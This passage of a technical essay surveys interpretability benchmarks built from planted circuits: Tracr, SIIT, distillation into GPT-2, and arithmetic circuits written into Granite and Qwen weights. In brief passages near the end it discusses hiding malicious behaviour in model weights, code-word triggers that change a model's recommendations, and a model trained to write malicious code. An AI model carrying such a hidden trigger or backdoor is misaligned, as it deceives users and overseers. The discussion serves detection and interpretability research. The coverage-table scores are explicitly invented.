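The special token occurs exactly once, so its share serves as a unit for counting. Another opening bracket is allowed only if the share of "a" minus the share of "b" is less than four of these units. Tracr uses the same token in a similar way to turn averages into counts, but here the method emerged from ordinary training rather than being planted.

For sorting, the planted algorithm differs from the one the trained model learned. Tracr's program finds each number's position by counting the smaller numbers. The trained model writes the sorted list one number at a time, and its main attention step looks for the smallest number larger than the one it just wrote. The different output formats probably explain part of the difference. Still, a suite can contain the right task and the right kind of program but plant an algorithm that a trained model wouldn't use.

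The five formal languages in the middle column show that doing well on longer inputs doesn't guarantee a short program. One is the set of strings that end in a 0 followed only by 2s. It has the same form as the b-and-e task that the extended version of C-RASP cannot express, yet a model with one layer and one head got every test string right. Another is brackets nested up to three deep, which is odd because the method worked for depths two, four and twelve. The depth-three model failed when Huang and colleagues fixed the scale of its layer normalisation. It might still contain a simple algorithm that their method can't extract.

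A model's accuracy on longer inputs does not fully determine whether it can be decompiled, although Bakalova (2026), in a blog post with the same title as the paper, writes that models which fail on longer inputs "cannot be decompiled". Huang and colleagues also trained ten models with different random seeds for each of the eight successful algorithmic tasks. On one task, they recovered programs from two models, although none of the ten was accurate on the longest inputs. On another, they recovered programs from only seven models, although all ten were accurate on those inputs.

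They also tried six models that were nearly perfect at the trained lengths but poor at longer ones. When a program only had to match the model at the trained lengths, the method could decompile three of the six but still failed on the rest. Some small transformers therefore solve a symbolic task almost perfectly without containing any short program that this method can find.

### From small models to large ones

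These results show that training does produce short programs, at least in small models with a single task. This answers the objection that planted circuits are unrealistic because short programs are an artificial kind of computation. But the share of tasks with a program, 17 of 28, is weak evidence about language models, because Huang and colleagues chose their tasks and models in ways that favour short programs. They took the tasks from earlier research on what transformers can express and learn, and for each one they kept the model that did best on longer inputs.

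A language model also learns from text that mixes grammar, world knowledge and many other things. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a simple RASP program could describe such a model as a whole, but they consider it plausible that the model contains small programs for particular tasks, with induction heads as their main example. They haven't tested the method on a language model, and it currently assumes a way of encoding positions that most recent models don't use.

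A small program is also harder to isolate in a language model than in a copying model, where nothing else competes for the residual stream. An induction head in a language model shares the stream with many unrelated computations, and other components may raise the same token's probability for other reasons. The copying model can show that the mechanism is learnable and what it looks like in isolation, but experiments on the language model itself are needed to find out how often it relies on the mechanism and how cleanly the mechanism can be separated.

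The premise that important computations are mostly non-symbolic is therefore too broad. It is plausible if "important" means contributing most to predictive performance, since predicting ordinary text depends heavily on grammar, associations and stored facts, but none of these studies measured how much each kind of computation contributes. For capability, the evidence is mixed. Multi-step answers depend on intermediate concepts that often behave like variables, but the steps between them draw on large stores of knowledge. For safety, the examples involve judgements about a whole context, which the benchmark suites don't include, but the examples don't establish how the model makes those judgements.

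### Whether methods perform differently

The premise about methods could mean that all methods do worse on the kinds of computation the benchmarks leave out, or that some do worse by a larger margin than others, which could also change their ranking.

Huang and colleagues found some evidence that performance depends on the kind of computation. When they couldn't replace a model's layer normalisation, they left it in place and searched for a sparse set of connections between components, as circuit-finding methods do. Most of these models needed a dense set to preserve their behaviour, whereas the models that yielded short programs could usually do without most of their connections. All the models were small transformers trained on exact tasks, so neither size nor subject matter explains the difference.

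However, a dense circuit would be correct if the model spreads its computation over most of its components. The correct circuits for these models aren't known, so nobody can tell whether the pruning found the right connections. The experiment also compares models that yielded programs with models that didn't, and the second group's computations may have little in common with statistical computation in a language model.

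There is better evidence that rankings can change with the task, since EAP and EAP-IG swapped places between tasks on Llama-3.1. But the change doesn't obviously match the division between symbolic and statistical computation. EAP-IG did better than EAP on arithmetic, which Nikankin and colleagues explain as a collection of heuristics, and worse on the colour questions, which would be fairly easy to write a program for.

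The J-space experiments have a similar ambiguity. Swaps worked well for countries but poorly for number words. The researchers suggest that the model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or may represent them inside it in a form that doesn't line up with the directions for number words. The difference would come from the model's computation under the first explanation and from the lens under the second.

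A direct test would plant both kinds of computation in otherwise similar models, with an answer key for each, and run the same methods on all of them. INTERPBENCH can't provide this comparison because it has only symbolic tasks, and MIB's language models can't provide it because they have no answer keys.

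## Ways to plant a wider range of computation

Comparing symbolic and statistical computation directly requires planted circuits that the current suites don't contain. Gupta and colleagues compare test models by how certain the ground truth is and how realistic the weights are. Designs also differ in the range of computations they allow, and none does well on all three criteria.

| Design | Computations it admits | Certainty of the ground truth | Surrounding model |
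|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled with Tracr | RASP programs on short inputs | Exact | None, and the weights are artificial |
| Trained with SIIT | Algorithms whose steps can each have a component | Tested with swaps | Small, with no other task |
| Several circuits in one model | The same, several at a time | Tested with swaps | Small, with shared MLPs |
| Distilled into a language model | RASP programs on short inputs | Known variables, unknown components | A real language model |
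| Written into a language model | Exact rules on inputs of limited length | Exact for the circuit, not for the whole model | A real language model beside an artificial circuit |
| Behaviour trained into a language model | Anything with enough examples | Known behaviour, unknown circuit | A real language model |

### Several circuits in one model

Many neurons in a language model are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. In *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits* (2024), Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso tried to reproduce this in small transformers with several planted circuits each.

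They wrote algorithms for four tasks: checking whether brackets balance, checking whether opening brackets outnumber closing ones, removing consecutive duplicates, and removing every letter that has appeared before. They first trained each algorithm into a transformer of its own, to confirm that SIIT could install it. Then they combined tasks as follows:

1. They put a label at the start of every input to identify its task.
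2. They assigned each step of each algorithm to an attention head or an MLP. The algorithms share MLPs but have separate attention heads, and one more head reads the label.
3. They trained a new transformer with SIIT on a mixture of inputs from the different tasks.

The label matters because the tasks reuse the same token numbers. In one example, token 2 is an opening bracket in one task and the letter "a" in another. Token 4 is the letter "c" and has no meaning in the bracket task. If a swap combines token 4 with the bracket label, the hand-written algorithm gets a random bracket instead. The expected answer is then partly random, which presumably adds some noise to the training.

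Anders and Garriga-Alonso also had to include many bracket strings that fail only one of the two tests for balance. A balanced string has to pass one test at every position and another at the end. If a string fails both, swapping the result of one test leaves the answer at "no", so the swap can't show whether the network has a separate component for that test.

Gupta and colleagues updated the weights three times per batch, once for each SIIT loss. Anders and Garriga-Alonso needed only one combined update after changing an optimiser setting so that the influence of past gradients faded sooner. More reliable training might bring back some of the attention tasks missing from INTERPBENCH. Anders and Garriga-Alonso also reviewed the models public at the time and report that some tasks didn't work as intended and that others were "pure memorization".

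Anders and Garriga-Alonso aimed for 100% accuracy without swaps, with swaps inside the circuit and with swaps outside it. These checks show which MLPs an algorithm uses, but not whether any neuron is polysemantic. An MLP with enough hidden units could use a separate group of them for each task, and none of the losses penalizes this. They hoped that training would mix the tasks, but ran out of time to check whether it did. They had also planned to use the models to test sparse autoencoders (SAEs), but they point out that if an SAE didn't find the expected features, either the SAE could be bad or SIIT could have failed to install the circuit as intended.

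A benchmark could also plant features that share attention heads. In *Further investigation of attention superposition*, Jermyn, Olah and Conerly train a toy model with fewer than five heads to represent five "attentional features", each with randomly generated attention patterns and fixed random output weights. A benchmark based on this would have an exact list of features, but the list couldn't serve as an answer key for individual heads, because training would determine how the heads share the features.

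### Distilling an algorithm into GPT-2

*Tracr-Injection* (Vergara-Browne and Soto, 2025) trained three RASP programs into separate copies of an existing language model, GPT-2-large. The first program checks that each of three kinds of brackets balances, but allows different kinds to cross, as in "[(])". The second counts the x's in a string of x's and y's, and the third adds two numbers up to 450.

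The method has four parts:

1. Vergara-Browne and Soto compile the program with Tracr and run the compiled model to get its residual stream after each layer.
2. They learn a linear map $W$ from GPT-2's residual stream to the compiled model's smaller one, and train GPT-2 so that the two match layer by layer.
3. They also train GPT-2 to answer correctly, and to keep its original predictions on ordinary web text.
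4. After the last matched layer, they keep the part of the residual stream that $W$ reads and replace the rest with the corresponding part from a different example. During training, later layers can therefore learn about the current input only through the part that is supposed to hold the program's variables.

If $h_i$ is GPT-2's residual stream after layer $i$ and $c_i$ is the compiled model's, the loss for the matching step is

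$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ALG}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=0}^{k}\left(1 - \cos(W h_i,\ c_i)\right),$$

where $k$ is the number of layers in the compiled model. The total loss adds this to the losses for correct answers and for web text, with equal weights.

The trained models scored 99.9% on brackets, 99.2% on counting and 95.0% on addition. Ordinary fine-tuning, without a planted algorithm, reached 100%, 99.8% and 99.7% on the same tasks. Neither method noticeably harmed the models' predictions on unrelated text.

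Researchers can use the linear map to read the program's variables, such as the number of opening brackets so far, from GPT-2 at every position. To test whether the model uses these variables, Vergara-Browne and Soto added noise to the directions that hold the answer and, for comparison, to the same number of random directions. Noise in the answer's directions did much more damage in the bracket model, the only one for which they present this result.

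Matching the residual stream doesn't guarantee that GPT-2 follows the program's steps, however. The loss compares the variables at each layer, but GPT-2 could compute a later variable directly from the tokens instead of from an earlier variable. The method also doesn't specify which heads and MLPs write the variables, so it provides no known circuit for checking the output of a circuit-finding method such as ACDC.

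Tests on unusual inputs suggest that the model and the program do differ:

| Task | Unusual input | Can the compiled program solve it? | With planted program | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | The last bracket is missing | Yes | 96.6% | 75.3% |
| Brackets | There is a fourth kind of bracket | No | 99.1% | 84.3% |
| Counting | All letters are x | Yes | 21.9% | 33.3% |
| Counting | Every y becomes a z | Yes | 4.6% | 3.0% |
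| Addition | The sum carries through every digit | Yes | 47.8% | 49.1% |
| Addition | The numbers have four digits | No | 0.9% | 6.6% |

Replacing y with z doesn't change the output of a program that only counts x's, yet the trained model's accuracy fell from 99.2% to 4.6%. "It counts the tokens equal to x" therefore doesn't describe the trained model correctly beyond its training data. The fourth kind of bracket shows the opposite mismatch, because GPT-2 solved a task the program doesn't cover. Vergara-Browne and Soto acknowledge that the model doesn't seem to represent the program's variables on inputs far from its training data. They hope that also training on the program's causal structure, as Geiger and colleagues did, will help.

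### Writing a circuit into finished weights

In *A CPU Inside an LLM*, Sah (2026) calculates the weights of an arithmetic circuit instead of training them, then adds them to two already trained language models, IBM's Granite 4.2 (3 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 (4 billion). The circuit adds, subtracts and multiplies whole numbers of up to six digits, with a limit on the size of products. The paper is a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed, so its results still need independent confirmation.

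The circuit has its own space. Both models have a residual stream of 2,560 dimensions, to which Sah adds 1,140 in Granite and 2,555 in Qwen. The circuit's weights connect only these new dimensions to each other, until it raises the logits of the answer's tokens at the end. A compiler can generate such circuits in five stages:

1. It reads the model's configuration and works out how numbers can split into tokens. Granite puts up to three digits in one token, which gives 51 possible patterns for numbers of up to six digits.
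2. It places each operation in the earliest layer where its inputs are available.
3. It assigns dimensions to the variables.
4. It turns movements between positions into attention heads or, in Qwen, into the recurrent layers that replace most of the attention layers.
5. It estimates how large the model's activations usually are, using eight ordinary sentences, and writes out the new weights.

A circuit in a real language model also has to handle the normalisation that Tracr leaves out. Before each layer, the model rescales the whole residual stream by a factor $\lambda$ that varies more than 250-fold between tokens and layers. If the circuit stores a value $x$, the next layer receives $\lambda x$, so a fixed threshold for $x$ doesn't work. Sah also stores a reference value $r$, which the layer receives as $\lambda r$, so the ratio of the two is still $x/r$.

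The MLPs in these models can't divide directly, but many hidden units together can approximate division. They use the function $\mathrm{SiLU}(s) = s/(1+e^{-s})$, for which

$$\frac{12}{\pi^2}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\mathrm{SiLU}(-e^{u}\lambda r)\,(-e^{u}\lambda x)\,du = \frac{x}{r}.$$

Each hidden unit computes the integrand at one value of $u$. Changing $\lambda$ only shifts the curve along the $u$ axis, so the area under it stays the same. With units 0.55 apart, the gaps between them cause a relative error below 0.00001.

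Sah laid out the main test circuits by hand from the same building blocks that the compiler uses. These are the results on 1,200 arithmetic problems at the models' usual numerical precision:

| | Granite 4.2 | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero weights in the circuit | 1.33 million | 2.39 million |
| Correct answers from the original model | 15.7% | 47.3% |
| Correct digits while the circuit is active | 99.2% | 100% |
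| Correct answers from the modified model | 97.1% | 99.5% |

The circuit should also stay inactive when there is nothing for it to calculate. Sah ran 10,400 other prompts, including news, code and unsupported formulas, and the circuit never changed the output scores. Across 4,392 reasoning questions, accuracy moved from 56.5% to 56.9% in Granite and from 66.1% to 66.4% in Qwen. A smaller circuit for logical formulas with three terms gave the right answer for all 576 formulas in each of three phrasings.

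The ground truth for the circuit itself is about as certain as Tracr's. But the circuit would be easy to find, because it occupies separate dimensions with almost no connections to the rest of the model. Sah warns that someone could hide malicious behaviour in a model this way, and recommends checking for unexpected dimensions, disconnected blocks of weights and extreme constants. An interpretability method could use the same signs to find the planted circuit without revealing anything about how it does arithmetic.

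Putting the circuit inside the original dimensions would make it less conspicuous but interfere with the information already stored there. When Sah cleared space for it there without retraining, Granite still got 97.5% of the problems right, but its perplexity on ordinary text rose from 14 to 1,743 (lower is better). Distillation avoids this damage by training the model around the new algorithm, but this training makes the answer key less certain.

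### When the language model has its own answer

Qwen could already solve almost half of Sah's problems, so the finished model contains at least two mechanisms for arithmetic. In the cases Sah examined most closely, the planted circuit raised the logits of correct tokens by at least 66. Suppose Qwen's original components give the right digit a logit 3 higher than that of its only rival. Removing those components would leave the right digit almost certain, and removing the circuit instead would still leave it with a probability of 95%. A method that removes one mechanism at a time could therefore conclude that neither matters. A method that reports both would describe the model correctly but lose points if the answer key contains only the planted circuit.

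A suite could use only problems that the original model gets wrong. That would leave 84% of the 1,200 problems for Granite and 53% for Qwen. But a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model lacks a relevant mechanism. Before training, GPT-2-large scored 0% on the yes-or-no bracket task, where guessing would get about half right, so it probably didn't answer yes or no at all. Qwen also scored 0% on the logical formulas, which Sah attributes to the model starting with an explanation instead of a truth value.

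During training, the model can also learn its own solution alongside the planted one. GPT-2-large mastered all three of Vergara-Browne and Soto's tasks with ordinary fine-tuning alone. Their replacement step prevents the model from bypassing the program's variables after the last matched layer, but it doesn't control how earlier layers compute them.

The original model can also misread a planted circuit's output. An early version of Sah's circuit wrote one digit per token, whereas Granite normally writes up to three. Accuracy on 60 grade-school maths problems fell from 68% to 37%, although the circuit's arithmetic was correct in 18 of the 19 new errors. For example, Granite continued after the digits 1, 2, 4 and 5 as if they were "1.2.4.5". After another correct result, it wrote "Wait, that's wrong". Accuracy recovered to 70% when Sah changed the circuit to write numbers in Granite's usual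 format.

Rounding errors made the circuit give five wrong products in Granite, and in four of these cases the model then generated text questioning the result, such as "42011? Let's compute:". The planted algorithm explains how the model produced the number, but not why it generated the text questioning it. It also doesn't explain Qwen's remaining failures. In all seven that Sah traced, the circuit calculated the right number and switched off, and the original model then added extra digits.

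For a model like this, researchers can specify in the answer key exactly what the planted circuit computes. But they can't assume that the model's final answer depends only on that circuit, and would have to check this for each prompt. Small SIIT models have a milder version of the problem, because several different algorithms can pass the swap test on the same network.

### Planted behaviours and beliefs

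Researchers can also train a language model to behave in a particular way without choosing the algorithm it uses. They might fine-tune it to recommend a product whenever a prompt contains a code word, or train it on documents that present a false claim as fact. The J-space researchers used a model of this kind, which had learned to write malicious code. Researchers know what they trained such a model to do or believe, but not which components are responsible.

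Many circuits could produce the code-word behaviour. One head might detect the word and write a general "recommend this" signal that later layers use, or the model might have learned separate associations for cooking, travel and work, each involving different components. Both circuits could give the same answers to every test prompt. Comparing the weights before and after ordinary fine-tuning doesn't narrow the circuit down to a few components either, because fine-tuning can change nearly all the weights slightly.

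Editing a fact directly, as in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, gives researchers more information because they know which matrix they changed and by how much. They still don't know every way the rest of the model retrieves and uses the new fact.

These models can test whether a method reveals that something is hidden or helps an investigator guess what it is. They suit computations that nobody can write as a program, including judgements about a long context. But researchers have to score a method on what it reveals about the behaviour, because they have no correct list of attention heads to compare with. They also know the behaviour for certain only on the prompts they have tried, since the model may have learned a broader or narrower rule than they intended.

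Sah's technique could in principle supply both kinds of knowledge by planting a circuit that detects a trigger and changes the model's output. But the trigger would have to be an exact rule, and the artificial weights would still reveal the circuit.

### A coverage table

A coverage table would show which kinds of computation a suite tests. The example below is for a hypothetical suite that contains INTERPBENCH's 85 different tasks, including the planted "Mary" and "John" circuit. The pointwise row also includes tasks that depend on a token's position. Counting includes finding the length of a list, and routing includes all other tasks that use information from elsewhere in the input. "Continuous" means that the answer key specifies a graded quantity stored along a curve or across several dimensions. "Multi-step" means that the model writes intermediate results and reads them back.

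The scores are invented and give the number of circuits that a method recovers completely.

| Kind of computation | Tasks available | Certainty of ground truth | Score reported separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 56 | High, tested with swaps | 54 of 56 (96%) |
| Routing between positions | 15 | High, tested with swaps | 9 of 15 (60%) |
| Counting | 14 | High, tested with swaps | 10 of 14 (71%) |
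| Continuous | 0 | No key specifies the encoding | None |
| Statistical | 0 | Partial: hidden Markov models have known beliefs but unknown components | None |
| Factual | 0 | Partial: constructed MLPs have known facts but no role for each neuron | None |
| Multi-step | 0 | Exact for the compiled SAT solver, which no suite includes | None |

The method recovers 73 of the 85 circuits, so its overall score would be 86%. Giving the three filled rows equal weight lowers the score to 76%. If all seven rows count equally, the average could be from 33% to 90%, depending on how the method does on the four empty rows.

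The boundaries between rows are partly a matter of judgement. Thurnherr and Scheurer's sorting program, for example, belongs under both counting and routing. The models that output a fraction are in the counting row because their answer keys don't specify how they store the number.

None of the planted circuits in GPT-2, Granite and Qwen would fill an empty row. They put bracket, counting, arithmetic and logic tasks into more realistic surroundings, but these tasks all follow exact rules. Sah's circuit writes multi-digit answers, but it calculates the whole result before it writes the first digit, so it doesn't count as multi-step here.

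The multi-step row would be the easiest to start filling, because researchers could derive the SAT solver's answer key from the program it comes from. For continuous quantities, SIIT would have to match subspaces instead of whole components, as Gupta and colleagues suggest. A factual row could use constructed MLPs if the scoring covered individual facts as well as whether a method finds the right MLP.

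A first statistical task would also be fairly easy to plant, because C-RASP can already express the counting that the two-state example with no switching requires. But a model that performs this task needs only a few components with clear roles. To test a method on hundreds of weak contributions, designers would have to specify how much each one adds and prevent training from redistributing them, which no existing suite does.
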